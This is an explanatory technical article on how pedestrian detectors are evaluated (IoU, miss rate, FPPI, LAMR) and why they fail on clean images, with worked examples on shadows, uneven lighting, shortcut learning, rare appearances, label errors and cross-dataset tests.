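# How pedestrian detectors fail on clean images: shadows, reflections, and the trade between missed pedestrians and false alarms

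## What does a pedestrian detector do, and what counts as an error?

A pedestrian detector is a trained model that finds people in an image. It returns a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score that is usually between 0 and 1. Carmakers build these models into automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Self-driving cars depend on them even more, because there is no driver to correct a mistake.

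A pedestrian detector can miss someone or report someone who is not there. Both errors happen on ordinary images from a working camera. A published error rate means little unless the reader knows the conventions used to count the errors. Many of these conventions go back to *Pedestrian Detection*, for which Dollár, Wojek and colleagues filmed about ten hours of driving around Los Angeles, labelled 350,000 boxes around pedestrians, and adapted the scoring rules of an earlier object-recognition contest. Braun, Krebs and colleagues later followed nearly the same rules in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), for which they marked over 238,200 people by hand in about 47,300 images from 31 European cities.

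### From image to boxes

Many current detectors look for everyone in the image at once, using several grids, from coarse to fine. For each cell, the network computes a possible box and a score for how strongly the pixels there resemble a person. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this kind, which detects people along with many other classes of object. Its dense output contains 8,400 candidate boxes per image, whether the street is full or empty.

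Most of those candidates score close to zero. But several neighbouring cells tend to produce good boxes around a real person, and the software has to reduce them to one. It usually does this with non-maximum suppression (NMS). The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains until none are left.

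This rule is crude, and it can delete correct boxes or keep duplicates. Braun and colleagues found pedestrians standing so close together that NMS deleted the box around one of them. They also found single pedestrians in unusual poses who kept two boxes, because the boxes differed too much in shape for the rule to treat them as duplicates. A stricter overlap limit removes more duplicates, but also more correct boxes around neighbouring pedestrians. YOLO26 also has an output that needs no NMS. Jocher and colleagues trained it to give one box per object directly, with at most 300 detections per image, but it is slightly less accurate.

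In the last step, the software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold and passes on the rest. (NMS and the threshold can run in either order, since NMS only deletes a box in favor of a higher-scoring one.) An engineer sets the threshold after training, and a lower setting generally means fewer missed pedestrians and more false alarms. The chosen threshold and its resulting error rates are together called the operating point.

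### When a box counts as a match

Detectors don't reproduce an annotator's box exactly, so a benchmark needs a rule for when two boxes are close enough to count as a match. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Dollár and colleagues required an IoU above 0.5, and later pedestrian benchmarks have mostly kept that threshold.

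Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A detected box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left, shares 3,000 pixels with it, and the two together cover 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, so the boxes match. If the detected box is 15 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 2,500 pixels and the combined area is 5,500, which gives an IoU of 0.45, too low for a match. The detector has still put a box on the pedestrian, but the evaluation now counts two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. The limit for a match is somewhat arbitrary, but Dollár and colleagues found that the results of sixteen detectors barely changed for any limit below about 0.6.

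Matching starts with the highest-scoring box and works down, and each labelled person can match only one box. This gives the three counts on which everything else rests:

- A true positive is an accepted box that matches a labelled pedestrian.
- A false positive, or false alarm, is an accepted box that matches no real pedestrian. Under the usual rule a second box on a person who already has one also goes into this count.
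- A false negative, or miss, is a real pedestrian for whom no accepted box counts as a match.

There is no useful count of true negatives, because nobody can say how many places in an image correctly contain no person.

The scoring rules also exclude some people. Annotators mark ignore regions, where a detection earns neither credit nor penalty. In EuroCity Persons, these regions cover people under 20 pixels tall and groups too dense to separate. The scoring also ignores people who are behind glass, sitting or lying down. Headline results usually cover only a "reasonable" subset, which in EuroCity Persons means people taller than 40 pixels and less than 40% hidden. Exclusion is fair when even the annotators could not identify a shape, but *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equivalent filter in CityPersons,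 another street-scene benchmark, can drop a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

Feifel and colleagues also object to simply counting false positives. They distinguish "ghost detections", which have nothing to do with any pedestrian, from boxes that are on a real person but are the wrong size or slightly off to one side. For a car, a box on empty road is a much worse error than two boxes on one person, but the standard count weights them equally.

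Misses, unlike false alarms, can also be sorted by the pedestrian's height, pose and direction of travel, so researchers can ask which people a detector misses most. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) does this for leg position, elbows and body orientation. It leaves false alarms out of the comparison because they involve no real person to classify.

### Miss rate, false positives per image, and LAMR

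Two ratios turn the counts into rates, for any threshold c:

miss rate(c) = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)

FPPI(c) = false positives / number of images

FPPI stands for false positives per image. The table applies both formulas to an invented set of ten images at one fixed threshold.

| Image | Labelled pedestrians | Accepted boxes | True positives | False negatives | False positives | What went wrong |
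|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | One box scored below the threshold |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Two boxes on one person |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | NMS deleted a neighbour's box |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A box on a poster |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No usable box on a distant person |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A box too far to one side |
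| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Total | 20 | 19 | 16 | 4 | 3 | |

The miss rate is 4/20, or 20%. The FPPI is 3/10, or 0.3. The camera used for EuroCity Persons recorded 20 images a second, and at that rate 0.3 false positives per image comes to six false boxes every second.

Both numbers move with the threshold, so neither one alone ranks two detectors. Researchers therefore vary the threshold, plot miss rate against FPPI, and condense the curve into the log-average miss rate (LAMR). They read off the miss rate at nine FPPI values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and average the logarithms:

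LAMR = exp( (1/9) × [ln m(0.01) + ln m(0.018) + … + ln m(1)] )

Here m(f) is the miss rate at the threshold whose FPPI comes closest to f without exceeding it. The result is a geometric mean, so two miss rates of 40% and 10% would average 20%, where the ordinary mean is 25%. Ten images are far too few for this calculation, because their FPPI can only change in steps of 0.1, and the four lowest reference points would all use a threshold with no false alarms.

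A lower LAMR is better. On the EuroCity Persons results page, the best daytime entry has a LAMR of 0.042 on the reasonable subset and 0.216 on heavily hidden people. LAMR averages the miss rates at nine thresholds, but a car runs at only one, so 0.042 does not mean that the detector misses 4% of pedestrians. Dollár and colleagues note that LAMR is usually close to the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image, which makes it a poor guide to the miss rate in a car that must stay well below that false-positive rate.

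### What "clean" means

A clean input is an image from a working sensor, with no added noise, weather damage or deliberate manipulation. Neighbouring fields use "clean" differently.

Corruption benchmarks start with clean images. Researchers add noise, blur or compression in graded steps and measure how much worse a model does. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applies 59 such operations, each at five strengths, to 5,000 images of everyday objects. Such studies commonly report the drop in performance. *AegisBench* (2026), which covers the detection of people from the air for search and rescue, divides the loss in recall (the share of people found) by the recall on clean images. If a detector finds 80% of people on clean images and 60% on corrupted copies, its relative drop is 25%. That figure does not include the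 20% of people it missed on the clean images.

Bad weather and dirty lenses degrade an image without anyone tampering with it. Fog hides people, and raindrops on the windscreen distort them. Braun and colleagues tagged images with raindrops, a passing wiper, motion blur or lens flare, so that users of the data can separate these images from the rest.

Deliberate attacks are different again, because someone designs a pattern to defeat the model. Papers on these attacks often use "clean" to mean only "not attacked". *AdvSerial* (2026), on printed patches that suppress pedestrian detection by roadside cameras, uses "clean inputs" to describe scenes in hard rain and fog, which are not clean in the sense used here.

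Night scenes count as clean if the sensor works as designed. Braun and colleagues note that their night recordings have low contrast and weak colour, but a working camera will record a dark street that way. Clean images can still be difficult for a detector. On the EuroCity Persons results page, the organisers' Faster R-CNN baseline has a log-average miss rate (LAMR) of 0.101 by day and 0.201 by night.

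Images taken in low sun can be hard to classify as clean or corrupted. When the sun casts long shadows across the road or leaves one pavement much brighter than the other, the image is clean, because the camera is recording what is there. When it shines straight into the lens, some of the light scatters inside and adds streaks and blobs that are not in the street. *PaniCar* (2025), which deals with driver-assistance cameras and emergency-vehicle lights, describes this lens flare and calls its effect on object detectors underexplored. *FlareX* (2025) treats flare as corruption and shows a few images in which a detector finds bicycles and motorcycles only after software has removed the flare. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, likewise groups sun glare with fog and airborne dust as "reduced roadway visibility". It is reasonable to treat shadows as part of the scene and flare as an effect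 of the camera, though one photograph taken at sunset can easily contain both.

### From camera to brake

In a car, the boxes are an intermediate product. The detector produces boxes for each camera image, and a tracker links boxes from successive images into one person's path and estimates the person's speed and direction. Decision software then predicts whether that path will cross the car's and determines whether to issue a warning, brake or do nothing yet. The brakes act only after these steps, and stopping the car also depends on the tyres' grip.

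The later stages exist partly because detection from single images is unreliable. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), on detecting people from off-road farm vehicles, gives 0.001 to 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable range for an automated system "with appropriate filtering". At that project's 7.5 images a second, this is between about one false box every two minutes and nearly one a second, too many for a vehicle to stop for each one. Tracking can also cover a short gap in detection. At 20 images a second and 30 km/h, the car moves about 40 cm between images, so missing a pedestrian in one image and finding them in the next makes almost no difference, although a benchmark records a full miss.

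The opposite also happens: a detection can be correct and too late. Feifel and colleagues estimate the distance an emergency stop needs as

d = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v × t

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the processing time. The 2 m is a margin, and the 4 m is the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. With 30 km/h, a slippery-road friction of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds of processing, they arrive at 22 m after rounding up. The same formula gives 61 m at 60 km/h. Dollár and colleagues make a similar point in seconds. With their low-resolution camera and a car at 55 km/h, a pedestrian 80 pixels tall is only 1.5 seconds away, and one 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away. A detector that reliably finds the first and not the second can score well on large pedestrians and still leave the car too little time.

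A car can fail to brake even when its detector has found the pedestrian. The tracker may have dropped the person, the software may have predicted that the paths would not cross, or the brakes may have acted too late. Even with crash reports, investigators can find it hard to tell which part failed. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 into Tesla's partial driving automation system, FSD, after crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In several of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, according to a statement that Just Auto reprints, the system "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are faults in different parts of the system. NHTSA formally alleges a defect in a third part, the software that should recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. The agency was still requesting data from Tesla in July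 2026, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

In automatic emergency braking (AEB) trials on a test track, an observer outside the car sees only whether it slowed and how fast it was going when it hit the dummy, which isn't enough to tell whether the detector failed. To determine that, testers need the boxes and scores that the car computed during the run. Without them, testers can repeat the run with the same car, speed and path, and change only how the dummy looks. If the car then stops for one outfit and not for another, the fault is probably somewhere in perception rather than in the brakes.

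## Why do detectors fail on clean images?

In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) went through the mistakes of one detector by hand to find out why it failed. The detector, Checkerboards, was then the best on the Caltech benchmark, which uses the Los Angeles footage from Dollár and colleagues. It filtered the image for edges and colours in ways that engineers had chosen, then turned the results into a score with a set of decision trees rather than a neural network. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, but newer ones share some of its weaknesses.

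### The errors of a 2016 detector

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that Checkerboards produced 0.1 false positives per image. Over 4,024 test images this came to 402 false alarms, and the detector missed 148 people. They sorted the false alarms into three groups:

- Background errors are boxes that touch no labelled person. They were the most common, and most of them were on vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights.
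- Localisation errors are boxes that overlap a labelled person without counting as a match. Most were second boxes on someone the detector had already found.
- Annotation errors are mistakes in the labels. Usually the annotators had forgotten to mark an ignore region, and in a few cases they had overlooked a pedestrian.

Background errors were more common, but localisation errors worsened the benchmark score just as much, because many of them had high confidence scores and passed even a strict threshold.

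Most of the 148 missed people were small or partly hidden. Checkerboards also gave low scores to cyclists and to people seen from the side. The researchers suspected this was because most people in the training images walk along the pavement, parallel to the car.

The researchers concluded that small pedestrians are hard to detect because a distant person covers few pixels. Small pedestrians also often look blurred, too dark or too bright, so the researchers tested whether poor image quality explained the misses by comparing each detection's size, blur and contrast with its score. Size was related to the score, but they found no link between low scores and either blur or low contrast.

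They also asked experts to mark the pedestrians in the same test images. The experts saw the images in random order, without the frames before and after, so they had the same information as the detector. Two experts marked the same subset, about a tenth of the images, and their results differed by one box. When the best detectors found about 95% of pedestrians, they made ten times as many errors as the experts. So the images contained enough information to find most of these pedestrians, but the detectors failed to use it.

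### Scores and gaps in newer detectors

On Caltech, the gap to the human annotators has since closed. The survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) described performance there as close to saturated. Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023), in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving*, then reported that their detector, LSFM, was the first to beat the human baseline. LSFM has a log-average miss rate (LAMR) of 0.87% in OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on caltech*, a list of published results. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) gives the human figure as 0.88%. The 0.01-point lead is too small to mean much, because at Caltech's average of 0.32 people per image, the test set would hold about 1,300 people, and missing one more would raise the miss rate by nearly 0.08 percentage points.

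Scores on other road benchmarks are further from zero. The table includes LSFM's result from OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on citypersons* and the best daytime entry from EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*. The benchmarks define "heavily hidden" slightly differently.

| Benchmark | Detector | LAMR, "reasonable" subset | LAMR, heavily hidden people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | LSFM, 2023 | 0.87% | 19.5% |
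| CityPersons | LSFM, 2023 | 8.5% | 31.9% |
| EuroCity Persons, day | SPNet w cascade, 2020 | 4.2% | 21.6% |

HyperAI, another site that collects results, lists a detector at 6.23% on CityPersons, so LSFM does not hold the record there. The EuroCity Persons entry is from March 2020, and the organisers have since closed the benchmark, so newer detectors cannot get an official score. Dense crowds remain much harder than street scenes. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) gives 38.9% as the state of the art on CrowdHuman, a set of web images with about 23 people in each.

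None of these averages shows which kinds of people a detector misses. In a 2025 study, Khoshkdahan and colleagues used 34,720 images from EuroCity Persons in which annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as ankles, elbows and eyes. This gave them 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels. They ran eight detectors, five of them trained specifically for pedestrians (ALFNet, Cascade R-CNN, CSP, F2DNet and MGAN). The other three were versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector. Two had no special training on pedestrians, and the researchers had trained the third further on CityPersons.

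At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% and MGAN 41.9%, but this isn't a fair ranking, because at the same threshold one detector may produce far more false alarms than another. The comparisons between groups of people are more useful, because they hold the detector and the threshold fixed:

| Group with more misses | Compared with | Average gap, percentage points |
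|---|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same point visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Both arms fairly straight | At least one elbow sharply bent | 4.9 |

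People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so a gap of a few points matters more for them than for people walking along the pavement. The Checkerboards detector had trouble with side views nine years earlier. The gaps kept the same direction when the researchers looked only at people taller than 110 pixels, so small size alone does not explain them.

### Accidental features

During training, software shows the network many boxes, some on people and some on background, and adjusts it to score people high and background low. This procedure doesn't specify which features to use. Any feature that separates the two groups in the training images lowers the error, even if it has nothing to do with being a person. Relying on such an unrelated feature is called shortcut learning.

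Suppose nearly everyone in a training set is standing on a pavement. Paving stones under a tall, narrow shape are then good evidence of a pedestrian, and a network can lower its error by using them. But it may give a low score to someone in the middle of the road, the person the car most needs to detect. Testing on images from the same streets won't reveal this problem, because people stand on pavements there too, so relying on paving stones also raises the test score.

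The large gap for hidden legs could partly come from a shortcut. Most pedestrians in a street dataset have visible legs, which are easy to recognise, so a detector may rely on them and miss a person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car. A simpler explanation is that an object covering someone's legs usually covers a large part of the body, leaving fewer pixels to recognise. The figures from Khoshkdahan and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Proving a shortcut would take pairs of images that differ in only one feature.

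### Rare appearances

Training minimises the average error over all examples, so a rare type of pedestrian has little influence on the trained network. A common measure of error for a labelled person is −ln(s), where s is the network's score. This error is close to zero when the score is near 1 and grows quickly as the score falls.

The CityPersons training images contain 19,238 people. Suppose 20 of them wear long hooded raincoats and the network gives each of these a score of 0.05, while everyone else gets 0.90. The error for each person in a raincoat is 3.0, which is very high, but the 20 together add only 0.003 to the average error. Raising everyone else's score from 0.90 to 0.91 would lower the average by 0.011. In this example, a tiny improvement on people the detector already finds reduces the average error more than three times as much as eliminating the error on everyone in a raincoat.

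Many detectors use a training loss that gives more weight to hard examples. This helps, but mislabeled examples also look hard, so they get more weight too. Test scores average over people, so a detector can miss everyone in a small group and still rank well.

Rarity does not explain every gap in detection. In the 2025 study, the detectors missed people with fairly straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though those with straighter arms were three times as common.

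### Background and labels

No dataset defines what "background" looks like, so the training software treats boxes that match no labelled person as examples to reject. These examples come only from places where the camera went. Hasan and colleagues describe the images in driving datasets as monotonous, and say that even EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 cities, has a limited variety of scenes. A detector trained on images with thousands of lamp posts will usually give lamp posts low scores. But the score for an object that never appeared in training depends on how much its features resemble a person's, which is one reason clothes on a rail, posters and reflections can cause false alarms.

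Learning to reject background can also cause misses. Someone standing with straight arms and legs together has an outline a bit like a post, and detectors have to learn to ignore posts. This would fit the higher miss rates for both postures, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test the explanation.

Labelling rules determine which shapes count as people. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), CityPersons divides humans into pedestrians, riders, people sitting down and people in unusual postures. A detector trained only on the pedestrian class is not rewarded for finding someone sitting on the kerb. If the training software treats that person as background, the detector learns to give them a low score. The same survey found mistakes in EuroCity Persons, including a scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian.

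Detectors also learn errors in their training labels. The Caltech annotators marked people in some video frames, and software filled in the boxes for the frames between, assuming that people moved in a straight line. People move up and down as they walk, so many of these boxes were slightly off. Zhang and colleagues labelled the images again more carefully and trained the same detector on both versions. Training on the old labels partly taught the detector to reproduce their errors. Its correct boxes had a median overlap (IoU) of 0.80 with the old labels and 0.77 with the new ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 after training on the new labels.

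In a separate comparison, removing only the wrong and missing labels from the training data, while keeping the badly aligned boxes, lowered the LAMR from 33.0% to 25.9%. Correcting the alignment as well lowered it only slightly further, to 25.7%.

### Scores that are not probabilities

A detector's score usually isn't a probability, even though it looks like one. If scores were calibrated, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 would be on real people. Training raises the scores for people and lowers the scores for background, which can put them in a useful order without making them calibrated. For an object unlike anything in the training data, even the order may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected image patches that the Checkerboards detector had scored similarly, and found pedestrians and background objects among both the high and the low scores.

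The same score can also mean different things in different detectors. In the 2025 study, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.25 increased Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 1.2% to 5.6%, but ALFNet's from 7.2% to 34.1%. ALFNet had detected over a quarter of all pedestrians only with boxes that scored below 0.25.

Even detectors of the same design can need different thresholds. Feifel and colleagues trained each of four designs eleven times on the same images, starting from different random values each time. For each trained detector, they found the highest threshold that kept the number of missed pedestrians to a minimum, counting only pedestrians who were nearby and clearly visible. This threshold varied greatly between detectors of the same design, and they concluded that engineers have to determine it separately for each one.

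Engineers can recalibrate a detector's confidence scores by comparing them with the correct labels on a separate set of images. This corrects the scores on average for scenes like those in that set, but it cannot show whether a score of 0.9 is reliable for a type of object that rarely appears there.

### Why removing noise does not help

None of the causes described so far is a defect in the image. Suppose x is a clean image, n is noise and D is a perfect noise filter, which turns x + n back into x. For any detector f,

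f(D(x + n)) = f(x)

At best, filtering restores the detector's result on the clean image x. If the detector misses a pedestrian in x, it still misses them after filtering, because training has already fixed which features it uses and how it scores them. Real filters are imperfect and can also smooth away some of the few pixels that a distant person covers.

Training on altered images has a similar limit. Feifel and colleagues, like many others, randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of their training images. This trains a detector to recognise people in darker pictures, but it adds no new postures, clothes or streets, and the labels stay the same.

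Night images are a partial exception, because even a working camera produces some grain in the dark. A filter might make a faint person easier to detect, but it would not correct a detector that has learned to rely on visible legs.

### Tests on unfamiliar datasets

If detectors rely on incidental features of their training data, they should do worse on images from elsewhere, even when those images are just as clean. Hasan and colleagues tested this by training detectors on one dataset and running them on another without adjustment. BGCNet and CSP are designed for pedestrians, while Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are general object detectors that the researchers trained on the same pedestrian images. The figures are LAMR on the "reasonable" subset.

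| Detector | Test on CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | Test on CityPersons, trained on Caltech | Test on Caltech, trained on Caltech | Test on Caltech, trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 8.8% | 41.4% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| CSP | 11.0% | 43.7% | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4% | 40.8% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2% | 36.5% | 6.2% | 8.8% |

Detectors trained on Caltech did very poorly on CityPersons, partly because the streets were unfamiliar and partly because the Caltech training data contain only 1,273 different people, against 19,238 in CityPersons. The tests on Caltech are better evidence that unfamiliar streets cause errors, because the detectors from elsewhere had trained on more people and more varied scenes and still did worse than detectors trained on Caltech itself. BGCNet's LAMR more than doubled. Cascade R-CNN's rose less, from 6.2% to 8.8%,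 which the researchers call "comparable" although it is an increase of about 40%.

Engineers can also design a detector to fit one dataset too closely. Hasan and colleagues compared two versions of an older Faster R-CNN, both trained on CityPersons. One version had adjustments for pedestrians, including changes to box shapes and image scaling. These adjustments improved its LAMR on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4% but worsened it on Caltech from 17.6% to 21.1%.

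A detector can do much worse on a dataset it wasn't trained on, even when the streets look similar. CityPersons and EuroCity Persons both show European cities from similar camera positions. On EuroCity Persons, Cascade R-CNN had a LAMR of 6.9% after training on that dataset and 17.4% after training on CityPersons. On CityPersons, however, it scored 10.9% after training on the larger EuroCity Persons set, slightly better than the 11.2% it scored after training on CityPersons itself.

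### Whether more data or larger models solve the problem

That last result supports the objection that these failures will disappear with enough data, and more data does help. Hasan and colleagues got their best results by training Cascade R-CNN first on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of surveillance and street images with 287,131 people, and then on EuroCity Persons. The detector's LAMR was 9.7% on CityPersons and 2.5% on Caltech, although it had trained on neither. Both results were better than those of the same design trained on each benchmark's own images.

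The type of data matters as well as the amount. Cascade R-CNN had a LAMR of 15.1% on CityPersons after training only on CrowdHuman's 339,565 people, worse than after training on CityPersons' own 19,238. Merging Wider Pedestrian, CrowdHuman and EuroCity Persons into one training set gave 10.9%, which was worse than training on Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons in sequence. Even that best sequence did not improve detection of heavily hidden people on CityPersons, where its LAMR was 37.7%, compared with 37.0% for a detector trained on CityPersons alone.

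Small networks, which suit the limited computers in cars, may also gain less from the same images. Trained only on EuroCity Persons, a version of Cascade R-CNN built on the compact MobileNet network scored 19.1% on CityPersons (lower is better), compared with 10.9% for the larger version. The small version's score fell to 11.4% when it was trained on Wider Pedestrian first.

A newer type of network is not always better on unfamiliar images. In an extended version of their study, *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (2022), the same group rebuilt Cascade R-CNN around a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of an image to relate to each other. The change lowered the LAMR from 11.2% to 9.2% when they trained and tested on CityPersons, but raised it from 36.5% to 41.9% when they trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. These are early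 results, and the group suspected that the transformer's settings still needed work. Khan and colleagues reported a year later that LSFM, a different design, generalises well to datasets it was not trained on.

Using a larger model did not remove the gaps in miss rate between groups of pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared a small and a large version of YOLOv12 with the same general training. At a threshold of 0.25, the large version missed slightly fewer people overall, 18.9% instead of 19.8%. But its extra miss rate for people with their legs together was slightly higher, at 12.1 percentage points instead of 11.4.

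Further training on pedestrians had mixed effects. In the small version, it cut the gap for a hidden left ankle from 32.7 to 20.9 points but widened the gap between side and back views from 3.7 to 7.9 points. The researchers correctly conclude that this training reduced the bias for most of the attributes they measured, but side views are an important exception for a car.

The strongest candidates for a solution are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and often text. Some can detect objects from a written description. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* describes them as needing only a text prompt and no further training. *LAB-Det* (2026) describes them as strong on general tasks but still in need of adapting for specialised fields with little data.

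Some evidence suggests that such models help with unfamiliar cameras. *MV2GF* (2026) uses a foundation model trained on the geometry of scenes to locate pedestrians from several cameras at once, and it handled new camera arrangements better than earlier methods. A car's front camera, however, has no second viewpoint from which to find someone behind a parked van. None of these three papers shows whether a foundation model would close the gaps for side views or hidden legs. A test like the one by Khoshkdahan and colleagues could show this if it also counted false alarms.

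## How do shadows and uneven light confuse a detector?

A shadow forms where an object blocks the light. *Revisiting Shadow Detection* (2019), which introduced a set of labelled photographs for training software to find shadows, distinguishes cast shadows, which fall on other surfaces, from self shadows, the parts of the object itself that get no direct light. A sunny street is full of both, and they can mislead a pedestrian detector in four ways:

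- A person in the shade can be exactly as bright as the sunlit road behind them, so the detector misses them for lack of contrast.
- The edge of a shadow can cross a person's body and break up the outline, which can also cause a miss.
- A cast shadow can have a human shape, and the detector may report it as a person.
- A shadow that begins at someone's feet can stretch the box around them until it no longer counts as a match.

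### A light coat in the shade

The brightness that a camera records from a matt surface, its luminance L, is proportional to the share of light the surface reflects (R, from 0 for black to 1 for white) multiplied by the light that reaches it (E):

L = R × E

Contrast compares the person's luminance with the background's:

contrast = (L of person − L of background) / L of background

Suppose a pedestrian in a light grey coat, with a reflectance of 0.5, stands in the shade of a building, where the light is a fifth as bright as full sun. Behind them is sunlit asphalt with a reflectance of 0.1.

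coat: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

asphalt: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The contrast is zero, even though the coat reflects five times as much light as the asphalt. If both were in the sun, or both in the same shade, the contrast would be 4. In this calculation, the coat disappears because the light is uneven, and shade alone wouldn't hide it.

Such an exact match will rarely cover a whole person. Dark trousers with a reflectance of 0.05 would have a luminance of 0.01 in the same shade, a tenth of the road's, so the legs would stand out. Colour helps too, because shade gets much of its light from the blue sky, which gives the coat a slightly different tint from the road. But if the coat still blends in, the detector has to recognise a person from legs and perhaps a face. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss more people when an object covers part of the body, and a coat that blends into the road could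 have a similar effect, although they did not test this.

*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System (PeCAS)* (2018) describes a small, very simple neural network that missed a pedestrian in one image. The pedestrian's clothes were about the same colour as the road, and the researchers suspected this was the reason, but they did not check whether the network would have found the same person in other clothes.

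### A shadow edge across the body

Suppose the building's shadow reaches only to the pedestrian's waist, so the upper half of the coat has a luminance of 0.5 and the lower half 0.1. The strongest edge in that part of the image then runs across the middle of the coat, where the luminance changes by a factor of five, while the lower half has no visible edge against the road.

The early layers of a detection network respond to edges, including the edges of shadows, and later layers combine them into larger shapes. If a shadow leaves a person with a bright patch that ends at the waist, the patch has the wrong proportions for a standing adult, so the detector may give the person a lower score. Trees and railings can cast many shadow edges across one person. Street datasets include plenty of people in partial shade, so detectors probably cope better with common shadow patterns than with rare ones.

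### Shadows with a human shape

On flat ground, the length of a shadow is the person's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. For a person 1.8 m tall with the sun at 10 degrees,

1.8 m / tan(10°) ≈ 10.2 m

With the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow would be only as long as the person is tall.

How much a shadow looks like a person depends on the shadow's direction. If a camera is 1.3 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 20 m away is 90 pixels tall in the image, with feet 65 pixels below the horizon.

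If the sun is straight ahead of the car, the shadow points towards the camera, and the shadow's head lies 9.8 m away, 133 pixels below the horizon. The shadow is 68 pixels tall, three-quarters of the pedestrian's height, and extends upside down from their feet. If the sun is to the side, the shadow is about 510 pixels wide and one or two pixels tall, which looks more like a painted line than a person. If the sun is behind the car, the pedestrian's legs hide most of the shadow.

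A shadow on a wall looks more like a person than one on the ground. If the pedestrian stands between the sun and a wall 3 m away, the lowest half metre of their body casts its shadow on the ground and the rest casts an upright, life-size silhouette on the wall. The silhouette is 1.27 m tall and includes the head, the torso and most of the legs.

Shadows at the feet also affect the box. Suppose the correct box around the pedestrian 20 m away is 37 pixels wide, and the detector's box also includes 38 pixels of shadow to the side, about 75 cm. The IoU is 37/75, or 0.49, so the benchmark counts a miss and a false alarm. If the box instead extends only downwards, over the whole 68-pixel shadow, the IoU is 90/158, or 0.57, and the benchmark counts a correct detection. This second box could be worse for a car, because software that estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box would place the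 pedestrian 9.8 m away instead of 20 m.

### How much evidence there is on cast shadows

Cast shadows caused well-known errors in older surveillance systems. Many of these systems had a fixed camera and marked every pixel that differed from the empty scene, so they marked shadows as well as people. *Shadow Detection* (2013), a survey of shadow-removal methods, describes how shadows joined several people into a single object and made trackers more likely to lose someone. It calls shadow removal an unavoidable step in building a reliable tracking system.

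Those results do not carry over directly to current detectors. Annotators draw boxes around bodies and leave out the shadows, so training discourages a detector from including shadows in its boxes. Running a detector on the same scene with and without a cast shadow would test the effect and is easy to do in a simulator, but published tests like this on current pedestrian detectors are hard to find. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how often a shadow causes a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the false alarms of the Checkerboards detector, shadows were not among the most common causes they named.

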